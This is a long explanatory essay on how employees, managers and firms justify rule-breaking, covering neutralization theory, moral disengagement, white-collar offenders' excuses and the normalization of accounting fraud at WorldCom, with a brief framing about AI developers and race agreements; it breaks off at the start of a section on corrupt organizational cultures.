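# How people in organizations justify breaking rules, and what the idea of an AI race adds

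## What does it mean to neutralize a rule?

A person neutralizes a rule when they accept it but find a reason why it does not bind them this time, then break it and go on thinking of themselves as honest. Most people have done this. The reason is a justification, meaning any account a person gives, to themselves or to others, of why a violation was acceptable or not their fault. A justification is called a neutralization if the person adopts it before the act and a rationalization if they construct it afterwards, though several of the older writers use "rationalization" for both. Criminologists developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s to explain dishonest businessmen, embezzlers and delinquent boys. Psychologists later developed much the same idea, which they called moral disengagement, and researchers who study organizations have used both to explain misconduct inside companies. The idea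 also applies to agreements to restrain AI development, because a developer who believes that rivals are racing ahead has a ready reason to think such an agreement does not bind them this time.

### Sutherland's businessmen and Cressey's embezzlers

In the 1930s criminologists mostly explained crime by poverty, or by the bad homes and mental defects they associated with poverty. Sutherland (1940), in *White-Collar Criminality*, objected that their samples came from courts and prisons, which rarely dealt with respectable men who falsified accounts or bribed buyers. His own hypothesis was that people learn crime from others who already practise it, a process he called differential association. Future white-collar offenders typically came from good homes and left college with some idealism, then landed in a line of business where lawbreaking was ordinary. He added that competitors drive even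 a businessman who wants to obey the law to adopt their methods. By 1947 his list of the things a criminal learns included rationalizations alongside techniques and motives. (He used the word for reasons that come before a crime as well as after it.)

For *White Collar Crime*, Sutherland (1949) went through the legal records of the seventy largest industrial and mercantile corporations in the United States and found that 97.1 percent had at least two adverse decisions against them. The men who ran these firms did not think of themselves as criminals. Sutherland attributed this partly to procedure, since hearings and commissions dealt with their offenses rather than police, and partly to their associates, who did not think of themselves as criminals either. They also had stock phrases that disguised the crime. An advertiser who lied could say that everyone puffs his wares. When a chemist hired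 by a food manufacturer to check its advertising called some of the claims "fraudulent", his manager told him to write instead that making them "would not be good policy". Sutherland took the order as a defense of the rationalization, but a manager who felt no guilt and feared a lawsuit would have given the same order, which weakens it as evidence.

Many of these businessmen despised the regulations, boasted in private of breaking them, and thought the real offense was passing the law, so they needed no excuse. The puzzle is about people who accept the rule, or at least the general standard of honesty behind it. Sutherland found shame more often among younger businessmen who had not yet absorbed the rationalizations of their trade, as we would expect if those rationalizations helped people avoid shame. His one example is a radio announcer who had to make extravagant claims for toothpaste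 and cigarettes and sometimes felt like vomiting afterwards.

Donald Cressey, who began his research under Sutherland, looked for the excuse in individual cases. In *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, Cressey (1952) reported on about 125 prisoners in Illinois, California and Indiana who had accepted a position of financial trust in good faith and then violated it. He interviewed them repeatedly over two years and concluded that people violated that trust only after finding a "key verbalization", a phrase that reconciled using the money with being trustworthy. The usual phrase was "borrowing". Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018) recount in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* that the embezzlers in Cressey's 1953 book rationalized that they "only borrowed the money". Men who had borrowed this way over a period, and believed they had not taken more than they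 could cover, did not consider themselves criminals at all.

Cressey also wanted to know whether the men had learned their methods and excuses from criminals. They had learned the methods at work, and an accountant told him that courses on detecting embezzlement teach a student everything needed to commit it. Cressey asked about the source of the excuses in at least four different ways, but in at least 80 percent of cases neither he nor the prisoner could name one. He thought such ideas were simply in circulation, like the idea that cheating a large, impersonal corporation is not "completely criminal". In an older example he quoted from the anthropologist Robert Lowie, Burmese fishermen, who as Buddhists must not kill animals, explained that they merely put the fish on the bank to dry after its long soaking, and that a fish foolish enough to die there had itself to blame.

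Cressey argued that the embezzlers had learned their excuses from other people, but he did not observe this. He could not conceive of anyone thinking of "borrowing" without having met the idea somewhere. His sample also contains only men who had stolen, so it doesn't show how many trusted employees have the same idea and leave the money alone. Still, his main finding held up when Klenowski and Copes (2013) repeated the test in *Looking Back at Other People's Money* and found strong evidence that verbalizations are important. They found less support for another condition in Cressey's theory, that the offender has a problem they feel unable to share with anyone.

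In a footnote that proved important, Cressey observed that a man who has to make his crime seem justified cannot have adopted criminal values completely.

### The five techniques

Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, built a theory on the same observation, this time about juvenile delinquents. They thought the facts did not fit a leading account, which held that delinquents live by a subculture that inverts the values of respectable society. Delinquents often feel guilt or shame when the police catch them. They admire honest people, and they resent it when someone accuses their heroes of a crime. They have rules about whom they may rob ("don't steal from friends"), which would be odd if they thought robbery was a virtue. Their families usually treat delinquency as wrong, even when the families break the law themselves. Much of the evidence on guilt consisted of clinicians'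 impressions, and Sykes and Matza admitted that it called for caution.

Sykes and Matza start from the observation that few social norms hold without exception. Norms are "qualified guides for action" that apply at some times, to some persons and in some circumstances. A soldier may kill an enemy in combat but not after taking him prisoner. Criminal law also allows exceptions, including self-defense, necessity and insanity. The delinquent claims more exceptions than a court or society at large would. He still accepts the rule but makes an exception for what he does, so he never has to argue that stealing is right. Sykes and Matza held that the exception comes before the act and makes it possible, a claim about timing that has caused problems ever since.

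They sorted these justifications into five techniques. Their examples come from street crime, but each has a counterpart at work. Suppose an engineer signs the record for a safety check that nobody did.

In denial of responsibility, a person blames the act on outside forces. The engineer can say, "The schedule left me no time to do the check." Sykes and Matza compared someone who reasons this way to a billiard ball, helplessly propelled from one situation into the next.

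In denial of injury, a person admits the act but disputes that it harmed anyone: "That valve has never failed, so nobody is worse off." Vandals call what they did mischief, and car thieves say they were borrowing the car, as Cressey's embezzlers said of the money.

In denial of the victim, the person admits the harm but says the other party deserved it: "The client squeezed us on price and is getting what it paid for." In a weaker form, which doesn't require a grudge, the offender may hardly be aware of the victim because the victim is absent, unknown or abstract, such as shareholders or distant customers.

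In condemnation of the condemners, the offender turns attention to the critics, for example by saying, "The inspectors who complain about us let bigger firms get away with worse." Sykes and Matza write that the offender has "changed the subject of the conversation".

Someone who appeals to higher loyalties ranks another duty above the rule: "I signed so that the crew would not lose the contract." Sykes and Matza had small groups in mind, such as siblings, gangs or friends, but people can reason the same way about a firm, a country or a cause. Of the techniques, this one comes closest to a real moral argument, because duties do sometimes conflict and the person may sincerely regret breaking the rule.

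Sykes and Matza offered all this as a hypothesis and called the research then available "scattered and fragmentary". They thought the techniques sometimes fail, since many delinquents feel guilty anyway. They also thought some offenders don't need them, because they live so far from conforming society that they have nothing to neutralize. Later researchers have added considerably to the list of techniques.

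### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura approached the problem through the study of self-control. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) argued that people refrain from acts that violate their standards because they expect to condemn themselves. The guilt and loss of self-respect a person suffers from a violation, apart from any penalty, are its moral cost. But anticipated self-condemnation restrains people only when something activates it. Bandura described eight mental steps that keep it inactive, and called them moral disengagement.

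Three of these steps concern the conduct itself. People give it a worthy purpose (moral justification), call it by a harmless name (euphemistic labeling), or compare it with something worse (advantageous comparison). The lawbreakers in Richard Nixon's administration called their criminal conspiracy a "game plan" and the conspirators "team players". People can also minimize their own part in the harm by pointing to a superior's orders (displacement of responsibility) or by spreading the decision over a committee or a long chain of small tasks (diffusion of responsibility). They can disregard or distort the consequences, like the American arms dealer who said of the uses of his weapons, "I don't ever want to know that." The last two steps concern the victims. People deny them human qualities (dehumanization) or blame them for what happens to them (attribution of blame).

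Bandura thought that people shift responsibility less openly in real organizations than in the laboratory. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks on command, the experimenter announced that he took full responsibility. Few managers would say this. They avoid asking obvious questions, signal what they want without ordering it, and call the result an isolated incident if it becomes public. Good functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors and very little responsibility for the effects of their actions, but they don't feel like mindless instruments.

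Bandura and two colleagues tested some of these conditions in a 1975 experiment. Supervisors were told to punish a group of problem solvers for poor performance with electric shocks, choosing the strength themselves, though no one actually received the shocks. Supervisors punished more harshly when they set the shock level jointly than when each answered for their own choice. They were also harsher toward people whom the experimenters had described in animal terms. They were harshest when both conditions were combined, and then they often voiced justifications as well. Because the experimenters varied the situation and not the justifications, the result does not settle whether the justifications produced the harshness or accompanied it.

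The overlap with the criminologists' list is plain, and Ribeaud and Eisner (2010) worked through it item by item in *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?*

| Sykes and Matza | Bandura |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Displacement of responsibility, diffusion of responsibility |
| Denial of injury | Disregard or distortion of consequences |
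| Denial of the victim | Dehumanization, attribution of blame |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Moral justification (a broader idea) |
| Only implied, in words such as "mischief" | Euphemistic labeling |
| No counterpart | Advantageous comparison |
| Condemnation of the condemners | No counterpart |

The two unmatched items are more alike than the table suggests. One of Bandura's examples of advantageous comparison is an apologist who defends a lawless politician by citing the misdeeds of past rival administrations, which also discredits the people complaining. Ribeaud and Eisner gave preadolescents questionnaires from both traditions and found that the scales measured essentially the same thing. This is decent evidence about children who excuse aggression, but the result may not hold for managers who excuse fraud.

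### A decision model with a moral cost

Economists have an account of lawbreaking that does without any of this. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, traces it from Jeremy Bentham to the economist Gary Becker and others. In its simplest form a fully informed offender weighs the gain from a violation against the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction. Moral cost can go into the same sum as one more term, although neither Becker's model nor Bandura's theory contains the combined formula. A person violates the rule when

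gain > (chance of detection × sanction) + moral cost

Suppose a person would gain 100 by breaking a rule, with a 10 percent chance of a sanction of 500 and a moral cost of 80. The expected penalty is 50, so the total cost is 130 and the person complies. If the person comes to think of the act as borrowing and the moral cost falls to 30, the total cost falls to 80, less than the gain, and the person breaks the rule even though the penalty hasn't changed. To restore compliance by enforcement alone, a regulator would have to raise the sanction from 500 to 700, or the chance of the sanction from 10 to 14 percent.

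In this example, the neutralization changes the decision only for gains between 80 and 130. Someone who stood to gain 60 would comply with or without the excuse, and someone who stood to gain 150 would break the rule either way. Without the excuse, the second person would bear the full moral cost of 80, so the model is consistent with people feeling guilty after a violation.

Moral cost can also be negative. Bandura noted that when people see a harmful act as serving a high moral purpose, they approve of themselves for doing it. If the moral cost is −20, a person will break a rule for a gain of 40 despite an expected penalty of 50, because self-approval worth 20 outweighs the material loss of 10. An appeal to higher loyalties could have this effect, and so could denial of the victim, where the offender takes the role of an avenger.

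Guilt has no unit of measurement, and the figures show only the direction of change. Some evidence does support including guilt in the calculation, however. Scholz reports that taxpayers' trust in government and sense of a duty to pay affected their compliance more than fear of being caught did. He also reports that American workplaces became safer after inspectors imposed penalties, while the size of the penalty hardly mattered. He attributes this to inspections drawing busy managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked. Violations of that kind are mistakes and don't involve weighing gain against guilt, so this finding isn't evidence for including it.

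Writers on regulation use the term amoral calculator for a person or firm whose moral cost is zero. Given the same gain and penalty, an amoral calculator breaks the rule without needing a justification, because the gain of 100 exceeds the expected penalty of 50. Only stronger enforcement helps, such as a sanction of 1,000 at the same odds or a 20 percent chance of detection. Sutherland suspected that corporations are closer to this type than any individual is, because one director's sentiments cancel another's in a boardroom. Outsiders often struggle to tell an amoral calculator from someone who needs an excuse, because an amoral calculator will also offer excuses in public if they might soften a judge or regulator. Taking the excuse away would reverse the decision of the person with a moral cost of 80 but would not change the amoral calculator's.

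## What do employees, managers and companies say to justify violations?

Most of what researchers know about justifications at work comes from people whom a court or newspaper has already exposed. *Denying the guilty mind* (Benson, 1985) describes how 24 convicted white-collar offenders accounted for their offenses. Four had fixed prices, six had broken tax laws, four had embezzled or misapplied money held in trust, and ten had committed fraud or made false statements. In such cases, the two sides usually agree on what happened and argue about intent. Nearly all the offenders denied that they were criminals at heart, and the reasons they gave depended heavily on what they had done.

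### Price-fixers

The four antitrust offenders, all from a single case in the contracting industry, had submitted bids they did not want to win. When a contractor who had enough work got a request from a valued customer, he would call a competitor for a price to put down. This saved him the cost of preparing a real bid and kept his name in front of the customer. One man called it a "technical violation". Another said the practice had existed before he entered the business, and compared it to brushing his teeth in the morning. They accused the prosecutors of chasing promotion and contrasted themselves with bank robbers, who sit down and plan a crime.

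Benson compared the contractors' reasoning to basketball. The rule against fouling regulates play, but trying to win is part of what it means to play. A player who fouls to stop a sure basket breaks the rule in order to win, and nobody thinks him wicked. The contractors saw survival in business the same way, so they put it before the law when the two conflicted. The comparison is too favorable to them, because a basketball player fouls in full view and the other side gets free throws, whereas a sham bid works only if the customer doesn't know about it.

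In 1961 a federal judge sentenced executives from the American electrical industry who, according to Time's *Corporations*, had spent seven years fixing prices and rigging bids on some $7 billion of heavy equipment. One of them, Westinghouse vice president John H. Chiles Jr., got 30 days in jail. His lawyer had told the court about his church work and his gifts to charities for crippled children and cancer victims, and added, "These men are not grasping, greedy, cutthroat competitors."

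The criminologist Gilbert Geis, who studied the case, concluded that the men had to neutralize what they did to keep seeing themselves as decent and law-abiding, as Schoultz and Flyghed (2019) recount in *From “We Didn’t Do It” to “We’ve Learned Our Lesson”*. Some of the testimony doesn't fit this conclusion well. L. B. Gezon, a former marketing manager at General Electric, told a Senate subcommittee, "I didn't expect to get caught," and said he had gone to great lengths to hide his part. Time judged that Gezon and nine other executives had feared being caught more than doing wrong. Fear of jail also helped break the conspiracy. Time reported that some of the electrical executives agreed to testify in return for immunity after a court jailed four Ohio businessmen in a different antitrust case in October 1959.

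Concealment shows only that a person expects a penalty. A man who sincerely regards price-fixing as a technicality still has good reason to hide it from people who might jail him. So although Gezon sounds like an amoral calculator, someone who weighs only gain and penalty, his concealment doesn't prove that he was one.

### Tax offenders, embezzlers and fraudsters

One of Benson's tax offenders said that "everybody cheats on their income tax" and put the figure at 95 percent. He added that he hadn't cheated himself and just hadn't known how to report the money. Another blamed his records, which were "one big mess". A third had paid certain employees in cash to save them tax, and said he did it out of feeling for them. None of the six offenders said the tax laws were illegitimate, as we would expect of people who accept a rule and look for an exception.

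The embezzlers were franker. Embezzlement cannot be accidental, and it is hard to present as a favor to the firm. They admitted that they had knowingly committed a crime, but presented it as a lapse in an honest life. One had fallen into debt trying to impress his wife. One said that with a truly "devious criminal mind" he could have stolen more. Benson noted that embezzlers have to hold back, because taking all the money would reveal the theft, so almost any of them could use this excuse. Cressey had found embezzlers who justified the theft by low pay or bad treatment, but none of Benson's did.

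Of the ten people convicted of fraud or false statements, seven said they were innocent, though each agreed that a fraud had taken place. Typically they said that associates had set them up. One man said his only crime was lacking the guts to report the others. The other three admitted their guilt, but one stressed that the bank had lost no money, and another, who had moved bad checks between accounts to keep a business open, compared the business to a dying patient. Benson explains the denials by pointing out that fraud means deliberately misleading someone, so a person who admits taking part has trouble claiming an innocent motive. That is easier for someone who breaks a tax law, which can happen through confusion or kindness.

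*Boiling the Frog Slowly* (Suh, 2018) reports more varied accounts from top executives who took part in fraudulent financial reporting. Some had gone along with other people's decisions or requests, or identified with a core group. Others had taken part deliberately, to help the company and to stay consistent with what they had already done. An executive could also get into wrongdoing by accident, while trying to fix a chaotic accounting system.

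Benson read his offenders' accounts as a defense against the trial, which turns a respectable citizen into a felon in front of family and friends. On this reading, offenders make whatever defense their particular crime still allows, which explains well why accounts differ between offenses. It also limits what the interviews can show, because a contractor's account after conviction may be quite different from what he told himself when he committed the crime.

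### Comparisons with other prisoners

White-collar offenders may not justify their crimes so differently from other offenders. *Revisiting the Guilty Mind* (Stadler and Benson, 2012) compared federal prison inmates convicted of white-collar offenses with inmates convicted of other crimes, and concluded that the two groups may think alike. Criminologists had believed for decades that white-collar offenders were unusually good at excusing themselves, but nobody had compared the groups directly. Benson himself still thought something similar in 2005, when he told Tri States Public Radio, in *White Collar Criminals Deny Guilt*, that white-collar offenders almost always give a long-winded answer about how no crime took place, while many street criminals admit breaking the law and explain why they had to. According to Kaptein and van Helvoort, 21 percent of the white-collar inmates in the 2012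 study denied any involvement in the wrongdoing that put them in prison. Most did not, and neither did most of Benson's earlier interviewees.

In a second comparison, Stadler, Benson and Francis Cullen used a survey of 366 federal prisoners, 78 of them white-collar offenders. According to the University of Cincinnati's *UC Research Examines How White-Collar Criminals Adjust to Prison Life* (2013), the results undercut another belief about such offenders, that they find prison especially hard.

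*Criminal Thinking and Identity in Male White-Collar Offenders* compared 57 white-collar inmates with other nonviolent prisoners and did find significant differences on some scales, including one for how central being a criminal is to a person's identity. Those scales measure more than excuses, so the finding doesn't contradict Stadler and Benson's. The safer conclusion is still that the offense shapes the excuse more than the offender's social class does. If so, the techniques that Sykes and Matza found among delinquent boys are a reasonable starting point for studying managers' excuses.

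### The retreat from one excuse to the next

By the 2010s researchers had named so many overlapping techniques that two studies of neutralization could easily be measuring different things. Kaptein and van Helvoort tried to put this in order. They searched the academic and professional literature for quoted excuses, merged the ones that were nearly the same, and had 1,251 left. (They made no distinction between excuses from before an act and excuses from after it.)

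In their scheme, a person can escape blame by denying either that they did anything wrong or that they were responsible for it. They can deny doing wrong by changing the facts or the norm, and deny responsibility by blaming the circumstances or some weakness of their own. Kaptein and van Helvoort divided these four categories into 12 techniques and 60 subtechniques.

| Category | Techniques | What the person concedes |
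|---|---|---|
| Distorting the facts | Casting doubt on the facts, denying them, inventing new ones | Nothing |
| Negating the norm | Dismissing the norm, appealing to another norm, making the violation look small by comparison | The facts |
| Blaming the circumstances | Pointing to limited options, a limited role, or pressure and temptation | The facts and the violation |
| Hiding behind oneself | Pleading imperfect knowledge, imperfect capabilities or imperfect intentions | The facts, the violation and some of the responsibility |

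Suppose a factory's permit allows 50 units of a pollutant a day. The monitor shows 70, the manager reports 45, and an inspector notices the difference. The manager first disputes the facts, saying the monitor is unreliable and nobody knows what the plant emitted. The inspector produces a calibration certificate from the same week. The manager then accepts the figure of 70 but disputes the rules. He says the limit was written for older plants, and an honest report would have closed the line and put 200 people out of work.

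The inspector replies that the law requires a true figure whatever the limit is. The manager then blames the circumstances, saying that head office refused to pay for a new filter and that his boss made it clear which number he wanted to see. Emails later show that the boss had not asked for any particular number. The manager can still say that he had no training on the form, was exhausted or panicked, but if those excuses fail too, he can only admit the violation.

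People who move to a later step give up the excuses before it. Once the manager has pleaded for the 200 jobs, he has accepted that the plant emitted 70 units, and he would look foolish going back to blaming the faulty monitor. Kaptein and van Helvoort therefore expect people to begin as early in the sequence as they can, so that they have more excuses left if the first one fails. They derived this order from logic and left it to others to test, and they allow that people may skip steps or take them in a different order. Real offenders can also combine excuses. The man who said that everybody cheats on their taxes, and that he hadn't, used a comparison and a denial at once.

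The manager also moves from one excuse to the next only when an inspector challenges him. Before he files the report, he has only himself to convince, so he can stop at the first excuse that satisfies him. That may well be the one about jobs, since he knows the monitor works and can't convince himself by blaming it.

Kaptein and van Helvoort tested whether other people could tell the 60 subtechniques apart by asking nine academics and practitioners to classify 30 randomly chosen examples from short descriptions. The nine chose the same subtechnique as the two researchers in 85 percent of cases and the same technique in 93 percent. More than a third of the panel disagreed on two examples, and the researchers revised the technique concerned. This is good agreement with 60 options, and it suggests that different researchers could use the labels consistently. It is not evidence that offenders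 retreat in the predicted order, and the collection of 1,251 different excuses from print doesn't show how common each one is at work.

### Legality, social weighting and the ledger

Some justifications suit firms especially well. One is legality, as in "It's legal, it's ethical", which Kaptein and van Helvoort treat as an appeal to another norm. The speaker answers a moral complaint by pointing to the law or to a contract. Businesses have lawyers to work out exactly what a rule allows, and sometimes the conduct is legal, but it may still break a standard that the speaker accepts. The contractors' "technical violation" is a similar but weaker claim, which admits a breach of the letter of the law but denies that the breach matters.

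Social weighting is the justification that others do the same or worse, or that the critics have no standing to object. The organization researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand wanted it to replace condemnation of the condemners on Sykes and Matza's list, because they regarded condemnation as one form of social weighting. Kaptein and van Helvoort keep the two apart. Someone who calls the inspectors hypocrites is dismissing the norm along with the people who enforce it. Saying "others are worse than we are" makes the violation look smaller but accepts the norm, so by their logic it is the weaker position.

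Social weighting often rests on a factual claim, and the claim can be true. Every one of Sutherland's seventy corporations had at least one legal decision against it, so an executive at one of them would have had some basis for saying that everybody did it. A related excuse, sometimes called the pioneer's lament, is "Why should I be the first?" The speaker says that good conduct is useless unless others join in. Kaptein and van Helvoort classify this as blaming the circumstances, because it makes the speaker's conduct depend on everyone else's.

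The ledger justification is the claim that past good conduct has earned someone the right to break a rule. The name comes from Carl Klockars, who wrote about a professional dealer in stolen goods. The standard form is "I've done more good than bad in my life." An employee who takes office supplies after years of hard work may use a slightly different version, in which the company owes him. Chiles's lawyer came close to a ledger argument when he listed his client's charities, but he was asking for mercy and did not claim that the donations made up for the price-fixing. A company can use this justification more broadly than a person can, because its donations and its violations usually come from different people.

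### What companies say in public

Lawyers and communications staff often write a company's statements, so the statements may not reflect what anyone at the company thinks. Schoultz and Flyghed collected more than 300 publications by three Swedish companies and more than 500 news items in which the companies defended themselves. Lundin Petroleum faced allegations of taking part in crimes against humanity in Sudan. Critics accused Stora Enso, a paper and pulp manufacturer, of grabbing land in Brazil and China, among other things. Telia, a telecommunications company, faced bribery charges over its entry into Uzbekistan.

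Schoultz and Flyghed sorted the defenses into 13 main types, several with subtypes. Many resemble the justifications that Sykes and Matza described. Stora Enso said a local contractor was responsible for the land grabbing. Lundin called the evidence against it partisan and misleading. Telia said it had to follow Uzbek law, which gave the police access to data on its network. All three companies also said that coming from a democratic country guaranteed that they had done less harm than another company would have. This is social weighting with a hypothetical competitor as the comparison, and it's hard to refute because nobody can check how much harm that competitor would have done.

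Other defenses are easier for an organization to use than for a person. A company can decline to comment because an investigation is under way, or announce that it now works with a respected human rights group. It can also blame a former manager and say it has changed. Lundin called prosecutors' interrogations of its people "dialogs". These defenses respond to an accusation, so they are unlikely to have helped anyone commit the original act. But in a separate analysis, Schoultz and Flyghed found that the companies were already using some justifications while planning and running the operations that later caused trouble. They appealed to economic development in the host country and denied knowing about a partner's connections.

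Schoultz and Flyghed also argue that when the public accepts one company's excuse, other companies can use it too. They don't test this, but if they are right, a public excuse could encourage later violations even if nobody at the first company believed it.

A company has reasons to deny wrongdoing whether or not its managers think it did wrong. Public relations consultants often advise a quick apology, but an apology can be used as evidence of guilt in court, so many companies express sympathy and admit nothing. Companies can also settle a case without admitting wrongdoing. General Electric consented to the *Final Judgment* in the Department of Justice's civil suit over heavy electrical equipment, which was entered without any admission on the facts or the law, so the judgment doesn't show what the company's directors thought about the price-fixing.

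The Telia case shows how closely a company's account can follow its legal position. Schoultz and Flyghed's *We Have Been Thrown Under the Bus* covers the case from 2007, when Telia entered Uzbekistan, to the trial of three former executives in 2018. In September 2012, a Swedish television program reported that Telia had made large payments to a company with links to Gulnara Karimova, the Uzbek president's daughter. The next day, the chief executive, Lars Nyberg, said he was convinced that Telia had not bribed anyone. He resigned a few months later.

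In September 2017 Telia agreed to pay $965 million to settle charges under American and Dutch law. It got a lower fine for cooperating, which included giving information about the individuals involved. It also promised that its representatives would not publicly contradict its acceptance of responsibility. The new chief executive then told the press that "a serious crime has been committed". At the Swedish trial, where Telia could not lose more than it had already agreed to pay, its lawyer said the company had no opinion on whether the payments were a crime.

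The three former executives, who faced up to six years in prison, continued to deny everything. Their main argument was that Karimova did not hold the kind of position that Swedish bribery law covered at the time. Their lawyers suggested that the payments might have been illegal under a law passed in 2012, which is a good legal argument but does little to justify the payments morally. The executives also said that they had heard only rumors about who was behind the company they paid, that the deals were normal business, and that the board had made the decisions. These defenses belong to different stages in Kaptein and van Helvoort's scheme, but the executives used them all at once. Stanley Cohen, a sociologist who studied how governments deny atrocities, had observed that official denials also combine defenses in this way. The court acquitted all three executives in February 2019, and the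 prosecutor appealed.

Nyberg may have believed his denial, and his successor may have believed the confession, but each statement suited the company's legal position at the time, so neither is much evidence of what the speaker believed. Messages that managers write to each other before anyone has accused them are better evidence, and so are admissions against the speaker's own interest, like Gezon's to the Senate. The same caution applies to what AI companies say in public about their competitors.

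## How does a violation become normal practice in an organization?

Accountants at WorldCom, an American telephone company that went bankrupt in 2002, left messages of this kind. In January 2000 head office asked one of them, named Wasserott, for another $60 million from the money set aside to pay other phone companies. "I only offered another 10M if he needs it," Wasserott told his supervisor. Head office took the $10 million, and he added, "Maybe we got off easy." He sounds as if he was negotiating a budget, but each transfer raised the profit that WorldCom reported to its shareholders, and nobody had shown that the money wasn't needed for those bills.

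A private excuse can explain why one person breaks a rule, but not how several accounting departments get used to breaking it. Researchers call that process the normalization of corruption if the people involved know they are doing wrong. In the normalization of deviance, people who believe they are acting properly gradually accept departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed.

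### Three processes

In 2003 Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand described three processes that together make corruption routine, and later researchers have mostly built on their account. They called the first institutionalization. *How Corruption is Tolerated in the Greek Public Sector* summarizes its phases: someone makes a corrupt decision, the organization builds it into its structures and procedures, and eventually the staff carry it out without asking whether it is right. Suppose a sales manager pays a bribe to win a contract, and the finance department creates a budget line called "local marketing" to cover it. The next year the line is already in the budget, so the clerk fills in the form without having to make a decision.

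The second process is rationalization, which Ashforth and Anand use to mean the justifications people give before the act as well as after it. These are much the same as the ones individual offenders give, but colleagues share them. A salesman who finds his own excuse a little weak may find it more convincing when he hears it from people he respects.

Socialization draws new people into the practice. Mergen, Özbilgin and Tekeste (2026) explain in *Normalization of toxicity in organizations* that it works through rewards for going along (cooptation), gradually deeper involvement (incrementalism), and situations that leave the newcomer complicit (compromise). A new member of the sales team might get a bonus on contracts that the bribes helped to win. Her manager might ask her to approve an expensive dinner, a few months later a watch, and then a payment. Or she might sign an expense claim before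 she learns what it was for, after which reporting the practice would mean reporting herself. Ashforth and Anand thought such groups often live in a "social cocoon", where no outsider hears and challenges their excuses.

Each process makes the others easier. Once the bribe is a budget line, the clerk can truthfully say that he only processes forms, an excuse the manager who paid the first bribe could not have used. Excuses also help with recruiting. A veteran can train a newcomer with a clear conscience if he thinks he is protecting jobs, but would find it awkward if he thought of himself as a criminal. Once the newcomer has taken part, she has her own reasons to believe the excuse. Without people like her to continue the routine, the bribery would end when those who started it left. Ashforth and Anand called the combination "an unholy trinity that actively resists change".

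Mergen and colleagues think Ashforth and Anand's model leaves a good deal unexplained. Ashforth and Anand name conditions that favor corruption, such as competitive pressure, but don't explain how those conditions start the three processes. Corruption may not have to begin with a first corrupt act in an honest company. Jenkins and Delbridge applied an extended version of the model to a firm whose employees had accepted lying as part of the job since its founding. The model seems to explain how corruption continues better than how it starts.

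### WorldCom from the first releases to routine

In *Report of Investigation* (2003), Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, new WorldCom directors who had played no part in the company's fraud, reconstructed it for the board. WorldCom paid other companies to carry its customers' calls, and these "line costs" made up about half of its expenses. Analysts watched the ratio of line costs to revenue, which WorldCom aimed to report as about 42 percent when it was typically above 50.

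In 1999 and 2000 its finance staff closed the gap by releasing accruals, the amounts a company sets aside for bills it expects. If the bills turn out smaller than expected, the company can properly release the surplus, which lowers its reported costs. From the second quarter of 1999 the controller, David Myers, and the director of general accounting, Buddy Yates, repeatedly told the domestic accounting group to release accruals without any analysis showing a surplus. The group released $40 million that quarter and $100 million the next. Companies routinely release accruals, so the first improper requests would have looked much like ordinary work.

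The accountants then changed WorldCom's policy of holding an accrual for 24 months in case the supplier corrected its bill. In early 2000 they cut the wait to 12 months, which freed more money, and when that ran low they cut it to 90 days. They told the auditors, Arthur Andersen, about both changes. Some of the accountants thought 90 days was reasonable, because most suppliers had informally agreed not to bill any later. But Beresford and colleagues concluded, as best they could determine, that the first cut resulted from head office's pressure for more releases.

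Several managers refused what head office asked of them.

| Request | Who refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million from the subsidiary UUNET, second quarter of 2000 | Its acting finance chief | Betty Vinson, an accountant at headquarters, made the entry centrally |
| $255 million from domestic line cost accruals, same quarter | Wasserott | The same amount came out of an accrual for other expenses |
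| $150 million from the wireless division, for the fourth quarter of 2000 | Its finance vice president | A manager at headquarters made the entry |
| $60 to $70 million more from domestic accruals, soon afterwards | Wasserott, with the support of senior executives | Myers and Yates stopped asking his group, and the finance staff found another method |

The $150 million entry shows how routine the practice had become. Renfroe, the manager who made it, told the investigators that he couldn't remember the entry or who had asked for it. He often got requests for large, round-dollar entries, and this one had not worried him. When an employee asked about it in August 2001, Yates joked in an email that he would have to kill the employee if he told him. The company's tax counsel had a subordinate tell the employee that they were familiar with the entry and that he should leave it alone, but the counsel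 later said that he hadn't been familiar with it.

Vinson's part grew quickly. A quarter after the $50 million entry, head office wanted an adjustment of $828 million, mostly taken from accruals set up for other purposes, such as taxes and bad debts. According to a University of New Mexico case study, she refused at first. She and a colleague, worried about supporting their families, gave in under pressure after a promise that it would happen only once. The next quarter, head office took $407 million from another tax accrual. By 2001 the large accruals were used up, and the finance staff began recording line costs as equipment purchases, which pushes the expense into later years. They moved $544 million this way in the first quarter and between $560 million and $841 million in each of the next four. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, Vinson took part in the scheme from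 at least the third quarter of 2000 to the first quarter of 2002.

The small steps at WorldCom came with rewards. According to Light Reading's *Reports*, the company was one of the best-paying employers in Mississippi, and its chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, gave key employees money as personal gifts or loans.

There is much less evidence for shared justifications. Beresford and colleagues could not interview Sullivan, Myers or Yates, and could question Vinson only about accounting procedures. Sullivan gave one justification in a memo he wrote on June 24, 2002, the day before WorldCom announced the false entries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*, he argued that the company was paying for capacity it would need later, so the costs were an investment. Internal auditors had already challenged the entries, so the memo doesn't show whether he or his staff believed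 this in 2001.

Beresford and colleagues put more weight on fear. Employees thought they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully, and few would take that risk. A frightened accountant may make the entry without any excuse and feel guilty about it. So WorldCom is good evidence for Ashforth and Anand's views on routines and recruitment, but it doesn't show that shared excuses were a major reason employees took part.

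### Employees who think they are at war

Campbell and Göritz (2014), in *Culture Corrupts!*, used 14 interviews to look for beliefs that corrupt organizations share. They studied corruption on the organization's behalf, such as bribing an official to win a contract. Campbell (2015), in *Organizational cultures’ impact on employees’ corruption*, gives a fuller account of the same interviews. Two interviewees had run a corrupt organization. The others knew such organizations from outside and included journalists, ombudsmen, consultants, academics, a judge and a police officer.

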